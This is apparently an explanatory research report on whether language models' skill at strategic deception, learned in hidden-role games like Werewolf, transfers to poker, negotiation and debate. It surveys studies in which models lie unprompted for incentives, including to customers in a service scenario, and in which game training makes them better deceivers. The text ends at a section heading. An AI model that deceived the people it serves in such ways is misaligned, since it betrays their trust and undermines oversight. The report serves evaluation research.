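# Does skill at strategic deception transfer between games, poker, negotiation and debate?

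## What the question means and what would count as transfer

Werewolf is a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. Each day the group talks and then votes to execute someone. The villagers win if they find the werewolves in time, which the werewolves try to prevent by lying, casting suspicion on the innocent, or sometimes keeping quiet. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play by writing what their character says and how it votes, and researchers have trained models to play well.

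Suppose one such model has learned to win as the werewolf. It then plays poker, negotiates the price of a used car, and debates before a judge, all settings where it could gain from another party's false belief. Does its training as the werewolf help it deceive there? If it does, a test of deception in one game is evidence of how well a model could deceive elsewhere, and developers who train on such games for other reasons may produce a better deceiver in general. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li et al., 2026) trains models on Werewolf to make them more socially intelligent, and warns that such games also reward deception. If the training does not help, a high score at Werewolf is little evidence of skill at anything else.

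### Deception, skill and tendency

Strategic deception means causing another party to hold a false belief because the belief serves one's goal. The means can be a lie, an omission, a truth chosen to mislead, or an action such as a large bet on a worthless hand. Some definitions are narrower. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) ties deception to untrue information, which would exclude misleading truths.

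Whether a false statement is strategic depends on why it was made. A language model may repeat a popular misconception only because the false version is common in the text it learned from, which is not strategic. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes this case from one in which a model favours a false statement for its expected misleading effect, though both can produce identical text.

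An experimenter can test to some degree whether falsehoods are strategic by changing what the speaker can gain from them. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play small two-player games. The model picks an action and sends the other player a message about it, and then the other player chooses. In one variant the other player has already chosen, so a false message can gain nothing. In another, every payoff is zero. The models generally misreported their actions more often when they could gain from it. Taylor and Bergen draw no conclusion about intentions from this. They use a functional definition, borrowed from research on animals, under which the only test is whether the misleading signal serves the goal set in the prompt.

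Omission is harder to classify. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) put four models in a game with four rooms, where entering one room loses points, and told only one model which room that was. They count the informed model as deceptive if it neither shares the information nor uses it to help the others. Some of the silence counted under this broad standard would fall outside the definition of strategic deception given here, because a player with no opinion about the rooms holds no false belief.

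Deceptive skill is how well an agent deceives when it tries to, whereas the tendency to deceive is how often it deceives when it could also act honestly. The rates in *Four Bridges* measure tendency. Without any instruction to deceive, GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in 6% of its runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived in all of theirs. Terra might still be excellent at deceiving when it tries.

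*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measures both how often a model lies and how often its lies succeed. The model acts as a customer-service agent. The testers first check that it knows what the customer is owed, then give it a business reason to deny the claim. With customers who started out distrustful, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9.38% of cases when it had only the incentive and in 87.50% when the prompt told it to lie. The increase reflects ability or obedience, but the test doesn't separate the two. The success rate is a closer measure of skill. About 5% of the instructed lies worked, compared with half of the uninstructed ones, though there were only about six uninstructed lies.

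Success also depended heavily on the customer's initial trust. Across 11 models, the success rate of uninstructed lies rose from about 18% when trust was low to 58% when it was high. Any score for deceptive skill is therefore relative to the person being deceived.

Training can change skill at deception and the tendency to deceive separately. When the same researchers fine-tuned a model on dialogues graded for deception, its lies became more successful in conversations without a conflicting incentive, but how often it lied when there was such an incentive showed no clear change. Tendency could also transfer without skill, for example if the werewolf player bluffed more often at the poker table than before and lost money by it.

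### The four domains

Hidden-role games, such as Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon, involve talk and voting in which a minority of players conceal their identity. In the version of Werewolf that He and colleagues use, two werewolves who know each other face four villagers. Each night the werewolves kill a player, and one villager (the Seer) learns whether a particular player is a werewolf. The werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the villagers. Because the rules assign the role of deceiver, a model's record as a werewolf is evidence of its skill at deception but very little evidence of its tendency to deceive.

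Poker players bet on cards that their opponents cannot see. A bluff is a bet or claim that implies a stronger position than the player holds. Research on language models often uses Kuhn poker, which has two players, a deck of three cards (jack, queen and king) and one round of betting. The jack always loses when cards are compared, but a player who bets with it may persuade an opponent holding the queen to fold. A player who always bet with the jack would soon persuade nobody, so bluffing well depends partly on randomising when to bluff. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) contrasts such one-shot randomisation with deception that builds trust over time and then exploits it.

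Negotiators usually don't reveal their reservation price, which is the worst price they would accept. A buyer who would pay 9,000 dollars for a car may claim that 7,000 is the limit, or may just not mention the 9,000. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classes hiding one's true preferences to gain a bargaining advantage as strategic omission. A negotiator can also do well honestly, by finding terms that suit both sides, so a good deal doesn't prove deception.

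In a debate, two speakers argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may know less about the subject than they do. A debater who deceives is trying to mislead the judge rather than the opponent, for example by quoting selectively or arguing confidently for an answer they have good reason to think false. A debater with the correct answer can win without deception.

### How models learn games and how researchers score them

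He and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on examples of the desired output. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate the turns that stronger models had played in 292 winning games, mainly so that it would produce messages and moves in the required format.

The next stage was reinforcement learning from game outcomes, in which the only reward is the result under the game's rules, apart from a penalty that He et al. added for unreadable moves. The model played each starting position eight times, and training made the moves from games with better-than-average results among those eight more likely. This reward does not score deception directly, so if the model deceives more skilfully afterwards, it does so because deceiving won games.

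In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models this way on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The main run by He and colleagues instead used a fixed opponent, the larger model Gemma-3-27B, so their model may have learned that opponent's habits. Researchers check for such narrow learning by testing a model against an unseen opponent and on a held-out game, neither of which appeared in training.

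Many results come as Elo ratings. Elo is a rating computed from wins and losses against rated opponents, and a difference in ratings translates into an expected share of wins:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings are each expected to win half their games. A lead of 100 points raises that to about 64%, and a lead of 400 to about 91%. Elo measures winning, by whatever means. A single rating for Werewolf mixes a model's games as a werewolf with its games as a villager, so *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 social games, also rates the concealed minority and the majority separately.

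### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that train a model in a source domain, the game in which it learns the skill, and then test it in a target domain. Only this design can show that training in one domain caused a change in another. On its own, it cannot show that the deception in the training caused the change, because practice at almost any game may teach a model to follow rules and plan ahead. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026), which did not study deception, fine-tuned models on one dialogue game and tested them on others. On some games, models improved more after training on a different game than after training on the same one. Training on spatial games, such as exploration, transferred best.

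Correlations across models are easier to obtain. Researchers score many models in several domains and check whether the same models do well in each. In *SocialGym*, He and colleagues ranked ten models on each family of games. The ranking for hidden-role games agreed closely with the ranking for games of open alliance-building, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. General ability could explain this agreement without a common talent for deception, since nobody has a hidden role in the alliance games, and the hidden-role ratings also correlated at 0.76 to 0.81 with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The order changed in the bluffing games, where Gemma3-4B came third and the much larger Gemma3-27B came last. A weak correlation like this is evidence against a single deceptive ability if the scores are reliable, but ten models is a small sample.

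Written strategies are the remaining source. *SocialGym* includes an experiment in which a model plays ten games of each source game against itself, writes a strategy playbook from the records, and reads it before later games. Playbooks written from the target game raised GPT-5-mini by 51 Elo points and Qwen3-32B by 22, although the second gain was within the margin of error. When the playbook came from two other hidden-role games, the changes were −13 and −45. Most of that loss was on the majority side. On the side that has to conceal itself, the changes were +39 and +27, but both margins of error included zero. The overall loss is therefore poor evidence that advice on deceiving fails to transfer.

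A playbook experiment tests whether written advice from one game is useful in another. The model itself does not change. A skill that the model learned through training but could not write down might transfer even when the playbook does not.

### The formula

Transfer is a change in target performance caused by training in the source domain, beyond what comparable training without deception produces. To measure it one needs a control-trained model, which receives the same amount and kind of training on a task without deception. Then:

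transfer = (target score after deception training − score before) − (control-trained model's score after training − its score before)

In an invented example, two copies of the same model each win 40% of their poker games. One copy then trains on the game Werewolf, playing a werewolf, and the other trains on a cooperative word game with no secrets.

| Invented example | Poker wins before | Poker wins after | Change |
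|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as a werewolf | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Control-trained | 40% | 68% | +28 points |
| Transfer | | | +2 points |

The second row shows that 28 of the 30 points a reader would otherwise credit to Werewolf come from training that involved no deception.

Even the 2-point difference is doubtful. If each trained model played 400 games of poker, the 95% margin of error from chance alone would be about 6 points either way, and each would have to play more than 4,000 games to distinguish a 2-point difference from zero. Results also vary between training runs. When He and colleagues repeated their main recipe, the second model won 38.1% of its held-out games, compared with 54.4% for the first after the same number of training steps. With only one run per condition, researchers could easily mistake a gap like that for transfer.

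A real study produced results similar to the invented example. Liu and colleagues tested their models on Truth and Deception, a game in which one player tries to mislead the other about which of two statements is true. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the untrained model won 49.6% of its games. After training on the negotiation game, it won 82.8%, a gain of 33.2 percentage points. But the model trained on tic-tac-toe, which involves no hidden information or lying, won 79.9%. If we treat tic-tac-toe as the control, negotiation training adds 2.9 points, and training on Kuhn poker, which led to an 81.6% win rate, adds 1.7.

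Liu and colleagues were studying reasoning and did not design tic-tac-toe as a control for deception, so these differences are only suggestive. When the three trained models played Truth and Deception against each other, the negotiation model kept a small lead, winning 55.8% of its games, while the poker model fell behind the tic-tac-toe model. A good part of the 30 points that all three share probably comes from format learning, which means learning to produce legal, readable moves rather than to play better. In Pig Dice, a simple dice game, every trained version won over 97% of its games. The untrained model won 0.2%, a rate that is hard to reach except by failing to make valid moves.

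The choice of control determines what the subtraction removes. A tic-tac-toe control removes gains from learning the format and some gains in planning, but it involves no conversation, so a gain in general persuasiveness would still look like a gain in deception. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) defines a "transfer value" of one game for another and divides it by how long the model plays the first game. The formula here doesn't adjust for training time, so it is fair only if both models train for the same length of time.

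### Near and far

Near transfer is transfer to a similar game, as from Werewolf to Avalon. Far transfer is transfer to a different kind of activity, as from Werewolf to poker or debate. Activities can be far from Werewolf in different ways. Poker in its simplest form has no talk, price negotiation has talk but no secret team, and debate adds a judge whom both sides address. In work by Hua and colleagues on six negotiation and coordination tasks, cited by He and colleagues, training on one task helped another most when the two had a similar structure of interaction.

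Their own results cover part of this range. Reinforcement learning on three hidden-role games raised Qwen3-4B's win rate on three held-out hidden-role games from 39.7% to 54.4%. In a wider tournament, the trained models showed no significant change in bluffing games such as Liar's Dice and Coup, while two of the three model sizes improved at bargaining. None of these comparisons includes a control-trained model, and the held-out win rate pools games in which the model had to hide with games in which it had to find the hider. The rise to 54.4% therefore shows improvement on similar games but may not reflect a transfer of deceptive skill. The bluffing result is clearer evidence against transfer to those games, although the tournament could have missed a small effect.

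## What deceiving requires in each domain

A werewolf posing as a villager and a poker player betting with a jack both profit when someone else draws the wrong conclusion, but they may use quite different abilities to deceive. Training in one domain should help in another to the extent that both require the same abilities.

### Six components of deceptive skill

Existing lists of what deception takes are broad. *AI Deception* (2025) sorts the relevant capabilities into perceiving, planning and performing. *From Hallucination to Scheming* names situational awareness, goal-directed behaviour and theory of mind, which is the ability to represent what others believe. A model probably needs some of each in every domain, so these lists give little reason to expect transfer to one domain rather than another. A narrower list separates the domains better:

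- tracking what others believe, including what they believe about the deceiver
- withholding information that would give the deceiver away
- making a false message plausible to a particular listener
- keeping a story consistent as it grows
- randomising, so that nobody can read the hidden facts from one's actions
- choosing when deception pays

Any planned deception seems to involve tracking what others believe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a 1983 argument by Wimmer and colleagues that a deceiver must understand that others can be wrong, because it uses the other party's false belief to reach its own goal. Deceiving gets harder with more listeners, because a story that satisfies a villager in Werewolf may be obviously false to the Seer.

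Withholding information is a separate skill from lying, and models can be bad at it. In the party game The Chameleon, every player except the chameleon knows which word on a list is the secret. Each player says one related word, and then the group votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping the vote or guessing the secret, so the others must show that they know the word without giving it away. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had models play with four players and 16 possible words. GPT-5 players identified a GPT-5 chameleon 64% of the time but won no games, because their clues had given the word away. They could have won 23% of games by giving clues unrelated to the secret and always voting for the first speaker, who is the chameleon a quarter of the time and would then guess the word one time in 16. Telling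 models to conceal more information barely helped, but directly altering a model's internal activations did increase concealment.

Choosing when to deceive is a different problem from deceiving well. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players make private agreements and then reveal their orders simultaneously. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, analysed twelve games whose human players had marked their own lies. Only 842 of 17,289 messages contained one, about 5%, in a game known for betrayal. To detect the traps among the proposals, the researchers took estimates of future reward from CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy at a human level, and calculated three quantities:

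- bait: what the victim would gain by accepting the proposal if the proposer kept the promise
- switch: what the victim loses if the proposer breaks it
- edge: what the proposer gains when the victim goes along with the proposal instead of following their own plan

A deceiver could use the same numbers to decide whether to lie. A false promise is worth making only if the edge is positive, and the victim has a reason to accept it only if the bait is positive too. The deceiver would also have to weigh the loss of trust, since the orders expose a broken promise in the same turn. A werewolf player gets less practice at deciding whether to deceive, because the role is assigned.

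### Poker: the bluff as a frequency

In Kuhn poker, each player puts 1 chip in the pot (the ante) and receives a card. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets 1 chip. After a bet, the other player either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. If the first player checks, the second may bet, and the first then calls or folds.

Suppose a player holds the queen and the opponent bets. The opponent has the jack or the king, and before the bet each was equally likely. The pot now holds 3 chips, and calling costs 1. Compared with folding, a call gains 3 chips if the bet was a bluff with the jack and loses 1 if the opponent has the king. If q is the share of these bets that are bluffs, calling and folding are equally good when

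3q − (1 − q) = 0, so q = 1/4.

Let j be the probability that the opponent bets when holding the jack, and k the probability with the king. Because the two cards are equally likely, bluffs make up j / (j + k) of the bets, and

j / (j + k) = 1/4, so j = k/3.

A good player therefore bets the jack one third as often as the king. A player who bluffs more than this can expect an opponent holding the queen to call every time. For example, if the bettor always bets the king and bets the jack 60% of the time, 37.5% of the bets are bluffs, and each call with the queen gains half a chip on average compared with folding. If the bettor bluffs too little, the opponent should always fold the queen, and the bettor wins nothing beyond the ante with the king.

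In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn found all the optimal strategies for both players. The second player has only one, which includes bluffing with the jack a third of the time after a check. The first player has many, and may bet the king with any probability as long as they bet the jack with a third of that probability. A first player who never bets either card never bluffs, but this strategy is also optimal, so no opponent can do better against it than against the others. An experimenter who counts the first player's bluffs therefore learns little about skill unless they also know how often that player bets the king.

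The calculation uses only the sizes of the pot and the bet and the odds of each card. Kuhn gives the second player's bluffing rate for any ante a and bet b as b / (2a + b), which is a third when the bet equals the ante and a fifth when the bet is half the ante. Once the bet reaches twice the ante, neither player needs to bluff. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* has a more general formula, which also gives one third for the pot and odds in Kuhn poker. Neither formula includes a particular opponent's beliefs or habits, and the player never has to speak. The bluff works even against someone who knows the whole strategy, because knowing that a quarter of the bets are bluffs doesn't reveal which ones.

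Such a bluff can mislead an opponent in a single hand. Before the bet, the player with the queen gives the bettor a 50% chance of holding the king, and afterwards 75%. If the bettor actually has the jack, the bet has moved that estimate away from the truth. Over many hands, however, the estimate is exactly right, because the bettor holds the king 75% of the time after such a bet. Poker players often describe bluffing as psychological insight. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) compares that description with the game-theoretic one, in which bluffing keeps a player unpredictable. Insight matters more against opponents who call too often or too rarely.

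Other games without talk have the same structure. *Bluffing in Scrabble* (2025) analyses an endgame in which a player can put the same word in either of two places. The best strategy is to choose one place two thirds of the time and the other one third of the time, at random, with the probabilities depending on the tiles held. Always bluffing is not an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only their own).

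Language models have difficulty with this kind of randomising. It requires choosing the right probabilities and then acting on them, and *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models on both. In a two-player guessing game, one player wins more by matching the other's choice. In equilibrium, this player should choose each option half the time, even if matching on one of them pays a much larger prize. When Foster raised that prize to eight times the base amount, each of the six models, reasoning step by step, picked that option in at least 95% of its replies. People chose it 96% of the time in an earlier experiment.

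Foster then removed the opponent and told the models what probabilities to use. None reliably followed them without a random-number tool, even when they could see their own earlier choices. They did much better with the tool, but an opponent could still exploit most of them in the guessing game. In the version with equal prizes, Gemma 4 picked whichever option came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had put each option first half the time, the average was 50%, which looked like perfect randomising. A poker-playing model's average bluffing rate could also hide a predictable pattern.

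Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* that models discuss pot odds and bluffing fluently but get the betting frequencies wrong. In a pilot experiment, they fine-tuned an open model on posts from a poker forum, and it learned vocabulary and rules of thumb without reliably learning the logic behind the frequencies. Explicit rules derived from a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium play, worked better, roughly halving the distance between the models' predicted frequencies and the solver's.

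### Negotiation: talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits the speaker to nothing, and can't be verified. A buyer's claim that $7,000 is their limit is usually cheap talk.

Such a message can still be informative. In an example from *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), an employer has to give Sally either a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays more, the employer learns nothing from her claim that she is able.

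Often the two sides' interests partly agree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an informed speaker then reveals, in equilibrium, only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she would like the employer to overestimate it by 0.05. Precise claims would not be credible, because the employer would discount them and she would exaggerate more to compensate. But she can credibly say whether her ability is below or above 0.4. The employer then estimates it at 0.2 or 0.7, the middle of each range. If her true ability is 0.3, she wants the employer to believe 0.35, which is closer to 0.2 than to 0.7, so she tells the truth. The further the two sides' interests diverge, the less information the speaker can credibly convey.

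It is hard to deceive a seller about a reservation price because every buyer wants a lower price, whatever the item is worth to them. *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) gives an example in which an item is worth 100, 50 or 10 dollars to the buyer, with probabilities of 5%, 30% and 65%. The seller, whose cost is either nothing or 40 dollars, does best to ask for 50. Both sides would gain on average if buyers honestly signalled whether their value was 50 dollars and the seller adjusted the price. But a buyer with that value gains nothing from honesty and could expect to gain 24 dollars by sending the other signal, so the seller ignores the signals. The paper proves that with one buyer, one seller and one item, no amount of cheap talk before the seller names a price can make either side better off.

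Talk becomes useful again when there is more to bargain over. In another of their examples, a car buyer states a preferred colour before learning which colour the dealer has, and both sides gain on average. The buyer has a reason to be honest, since lying could bring a discount on the wrong car. But once listeners have some reason to believe statements about preferences, a speaker may gain from a false one.

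A negotiator can deceive by feigning interest in an item, then giving it up in exchange for something they do want. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing three things from an office they shared, and they toss a coin for anything they both want.

| Invented example | Desk | Chair | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ann | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value to Ben | 0 | 4 | 5 |

If both are honest, Ann takes the desk, Ben takes the lamp, and they toss for the chair. Ann can expect 8 points and Ben 7. Now suppose Ann says she wants the lamp as well, and offers to let Ben have it if she can have the chair. Ben thinks the alternative is to toss for both, which would give him 4.5 points on average, so he accepts the lamp, which is worth 5 to him. Ann ends up with 10. If Ben refuses and they toss for both, she can still expect 8, the same as if she had been honest.

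The lie works only if Ann tracks Ben's beliefs. She has to guess that he wants the lamp, and he must not know that she doesn't want it. If Ben realises that anyone in her place would say the same thing, he should discount it as he would a claim about a reservation price. Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory implies they should, which gives a liar a chance of being believed.

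### Hidden-role games: keeping up an identity

A werewolf has to sound like someone who doesn't know who the werewolves are. It must appear to form its suspicions from the discussion, act surprised at deaths it arranged, and vote in line with the suspicions it has stated. The chameleon has to hide ignorance instead of knowledge, by sounding like someone who knows the secret word.

Deception gets harder with each turn because everything a werewolf has said limits what it can say next, and the other players can compare notes. Suppose a werewolf claims on the first day to be the Seer and says that Dana is a werewolf. The real Seer knows this is a lie, but exposing it means becoming the werewolves' next target. If the group executes Dana and the rules then reveal her role, the group learns that the claim was false. If her role stays secret, the werewolf has to invent another result the next morning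 and explain why the werewolves have left a self-declared Seer alive. A fellow werewolf who defends the false Seer too readily may give both away.

A werewolf, on the other hand, only has to fool enough players to win the vote, so it can give up on the Seer and work on the rest. To do this, it has to estimate separately what each player knows and whom each one trusts. Randomising matters less, although regular opponents would soon learn to spot a werewolf that opened every game with the same false claim.

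A model that is good at detecting deception or disclosing information isn't necessarily good at deceiving. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) scored ten models separately on deceiving, detecting the deceiver and disclosing useful information in Mini-Mafia, a small version of Mafia. Different models were good at different roles, and larger ones had no consistent advantage. Grok 3 Mini, a small model, identified the deceiver 85.7% of the time, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4 managed 50.6%, about what random voting would achieve.

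### Debate: a judge and an objecting opponent

A debater arguing for a false answer has to persuade the judge even though an opponent who may know the same facts gets to reply. The debater has no identity to hide, because the judge already knows that the two sides disagree and that at least one is wrong.

Omission is a weaker tool in debate than in negotiation, since the opponent can supply whatever the debater leaves out. Suppose two debaters have read a ship's log that the judge has not, and they dispute whether the captain was aboard when a fire broke out at one in the morning. According to the log, he went ashore at eleven, came back at half past one, and was directing the hoses at two. The debater who argues that he was aboard quotes only the entry for two o'clock, which is accurate but misleading. The opponent then quotes the entry for eleven. The debater can suggest that the captain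 returned before the fire, but this fails as soon as the opponent quotes the entry for half past one. A better deceiver would prepare for these objections and choose a claim whose refutation is hard to find or hard for the judge to follow.

The judge's ability to check claims also matters. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two traditions in the theory of communication. In one, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify what they say. The other is cheap talk. A debate about a text falls under both if the judge can check quotations but has to rely on the debaters to interpret them. A dishonest debater would then do best to quote accurately and mislead about what the quotations mean.

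### Which components should carry over

The ratings below are judgements based on the rules of each domain. Nobody has measured them.

| | Hidden-role games | Kuhn poker | Negotiation | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking beliefs | High: several listeners who know different things | Low in equilibrium | High when there are several items, lower for one price | High: the judge's beliefs and the opponent's likely replies |
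| Withholding information | High | High, through betting patterns | High | Medium: the opponent can reveal it |
| Plausible false messages | High | None | Medium to high | High |
| Consistent story | High, over several days | None within a hand | Medium | High, under direct challenge |
| Randomising | Low to medium | High | Low to medium | Low |
| Choosing when deception pays | Medium: the role is fixed, the lies are not | High, but a formula gives the answer | High: a lie can cost the deal or later trust | Low if someone else assigns the side |
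| Can others check claims later? | Partly, through votes, deaths and the Seer | Only if someone calls; a successful bluff stays hidden | Rarely for reservation prices | Often for quotations, less often for interpretations |

Hidden-role games and debate have the most in common, since both reward a plausible story that survives questioning. Training a model to play the werewolf should therefore help it in debate, especially when it has to defend the false answer. If its win rate rises equally for true and false answers, it has probably become more persuasive in general, or just better at the debate format.

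In negotiation, Werewolf training should help more with bargaining over several items, where a player can benefit from feigning interest in one of them, than with haggling over a single price, where a sensible listener ignores most claims. Researchers could test this by running the same negotiation with and without free messages. If the training still helps when players can only exchange offers, that gain didn't come from telling better lies. Diplomacy may prepare players better than Werewolf for long business relationships, because they have to decide when a lie is worth the lost trust.

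Skill should transfer only weakly between Werewolf and Kuhn poker, in either direction. A liar in Werewolf benefits from the listener's ignorance and can improve a lie by fitting it to what the listener knows. An equilibrium bluff in Kuhn poker works even if the opponent knows the bluffer's whole strategy, and a more convincing manner doesn't improve it. Poker training should transfer better to other games that require randomising but no talk, such as Foster's guessing game.

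Skill at deception might still transfer between games, because predicting what others will infer from one's actions helps in both Werewolf and poker, and a model might learn to do this in any game. If so, a model trained on poker should give less revealing clues in The Chameleon than a control-trained model does. Likewise, Werewolf training should bring a model's rate of betting the jack closer to a third of its rate of betting the king, not just raise it. The test should include a random-number tool, so that a failure to randomise doesn't hide a better choice of probabilities.

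## Training a model in hidden-role games and testing it in others

If deceptive skill transfers anywhere, it should transfer between hidden-role games. A Qwen3-4B model that He and colleagues trained on such games won more often at three others it had never practised. But the gain from training in its play as the hidden side disappeared when it faced an opponent it had not trained against.

### The games and the training loop

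The model was trained on Werewolf, Undercover and Insider. In Undercover, four players share a secret word, such as "vacuum cleaner", and two have a related one, such as "lawn mower". Each player describes their word in a sentence, and then the group votes to eliminate someone. In Insider, the players ask yes/no questions to find a secret word that one of them already knows, then vote on who knew it.

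The held-out games were Chameleon, Spyfall and Resistance. Spyfall is like Chameleon, except that the secret is a location and the players question each other about it. Resistance has two spies among five players. The group approves teams for missions, and a spy on a team can secretly play a card that makes the mission fail. The spies win after three failed missions.

Once the model had learned to imitate winning players, reinforcement learning repeated these steps:

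1. Draw 36 starting positions, 12 from each training game. A starting position fixes the seating and the roles.
2. Put the model in one seat. Frozen copies of the fine-tuned model play its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B plays the other side.
3. Play each starting position eight times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the eight games differ.
4. Give each game a positive reward for a win or a negative one for a loss, with a penalty for unreadable moves.
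5. Score each game against the other games from the same starting position.
6. Give that score to every turn the model took in the game. Then adjust the model so that turns with positive scores become more likely and turns with negative scores less likely, without letting it drift too far from the fine-tuned version.

The formula in the fifth step is

score = (reward − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

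Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the model wins two of its eight games as a werewolf. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so each win scores about 1.7 and each loss about −0.6. If it had won six, each win would have scored only about 0.6. Rare wins from difficult positions therefore affect training the most, and the model learns nothing from a position where it wins or loses all eight games.

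Every turn in a game gets the same score, so when the werewolves win, a clumsy lie gets as much credit as the lie that won the game. Training can separate the two only over many games. The main run had 180 updates, or almost 52,000 games.

In the test, the model controlled a whole team instead of one player. It played 720 matches against each opponent, 60 on each side of each of the six games.

### Results on new games

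| Qwen3-4B's wins against Gemma-3-27B | Training games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Main run, 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Main run, 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |
| Rerun, 180 updates | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Ten lighter runs, 240 updates (mean) | 75.0% | 45.8% |

Imitation raised the win rate by 23 points on the training games but by only 1 point on the held-out games. Reinforcement learning raised the win rate on both. After 180 updates, the small model won almost as many held-out games as GPT-4o, which won 57.8% against the same opponent.

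The held-out gain of 15 points is probably an overestimate, because He and colleagues report the main run at the point where it did best on the held-out games. The rerun reached 51.4% after 60 updates but had fallen below the fine-tuned model by update 180. The ten lighter runs, which used half as many games per update, give a fairer estimate because the researchers evaluated them all at a fixed point. All ten finished above the fine-tuned model, between 40.6% and 50.8%, with an average gain of about 6 points. The main recipe also produced held-out gains in two other sizes of the model, 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 7 for Qwen3-32B.

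Longer training kept improving the model on the games it practised but made it worse on the others. Two hidden roles account for the decline. Between updates 180 and 240, the model's wins as the Resistance spies fell from 52 out of 60 to 27, and its wins as the Chameleon fell from 58 to 40. Together, that is 43 fewer wins, more than the net loss of about 35 across all the held-out games.

In these roles, the model mainly lost skills other than deception. As a Resistance spy, it went from playing the fail card on 98% of its missions to 60%. When caught as the Chameleon, it went from naming the secret word 92% of the time to 37%. In one game it announced that it needed to eat some cheese and then guessed "moo", which had been its own clue. Working out a word from clues is inference, and playing a fail card reveals that there was a spy on the team. These two roles accounted for 110 of the roughly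 196 held-out games that the model won at its best point, so even wins on the hidden side are an unreliable measure of deceptive skill.

### The hidden side and the majority side

He and colleagues also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played against in training. The next table separates games in which the model had to stay hidden from those in which it had to find the hidden players. Each percentage comes from 360 games, half of them training games and half held-out.

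| Qwen3-4B's wins over all six games | Untrained | Fine-tuned | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority side, against Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| Majority side, against Qwen3.8-27B (unseen) | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |
| Hidden side, against Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8-27B (unseen) | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

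On the majority side, 180 updates of reinforcement learning added about 16 points against either opponent. On the hidden side, they added 22.5 points against Gemma and nothing against Qwen3.8.

A flat result from 360 games doesn't prove that nothing changed. If we treat the games as independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two rates of 37.5% is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625 / 360) ≈ 0.07

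The true change could therefore be as much as about 7 points in either direction. A 7-point gain would matter, but it would be less than a third of the gain against Gemma. The hidden side's two gains differ by 22.5 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so luck in the games probably doesn't explain the difference.

These margins don't include variation between training runs. The split by side comes from the main run alone, and another run might produce a different split.

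Reinforcement learning did not raise the model's win rate against Qwen3.8-27B. The more likely explanation is the one He and colleagues suggest, that the model learned to deceive Gemma in particular. Another possibility is that Qwen3.8 is harder to fool, so a real improvement in deception might not be enough to beat it. The untrained model won only 26.7% of its games as the hidden side against Qwen3.8, compared with 45.8% against Gemma. But imitation had already raised the win rate against Qwen3.8 by 11 points, probably in part because the share of the model's speeches that were incoherent fell from 17% to 5% during that stage.

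Some of what the model learned does not depend on how Gemma plays. In a self-play experiment, one model controlled both teams and never played Gemma in training. After 40 updates, it won 68.6% of matches against Gemma in the games it had trained on, the same as the main recipe at that stage. It collapsed at around update 90, producing text until it reached the length limit. He et al. don't break down the self-play result by side, so it may mostly reflect better play by the majority.

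In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), self-play training of a Qwen3-4B model on Werewolf raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. That is a large gain within one game, but it doesn't show that the model's lies would work on a different listener. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), which studied how models predict their opponents, found that training improved play against a familiar opponent, while transfer depended on the role.

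### How the deception changed

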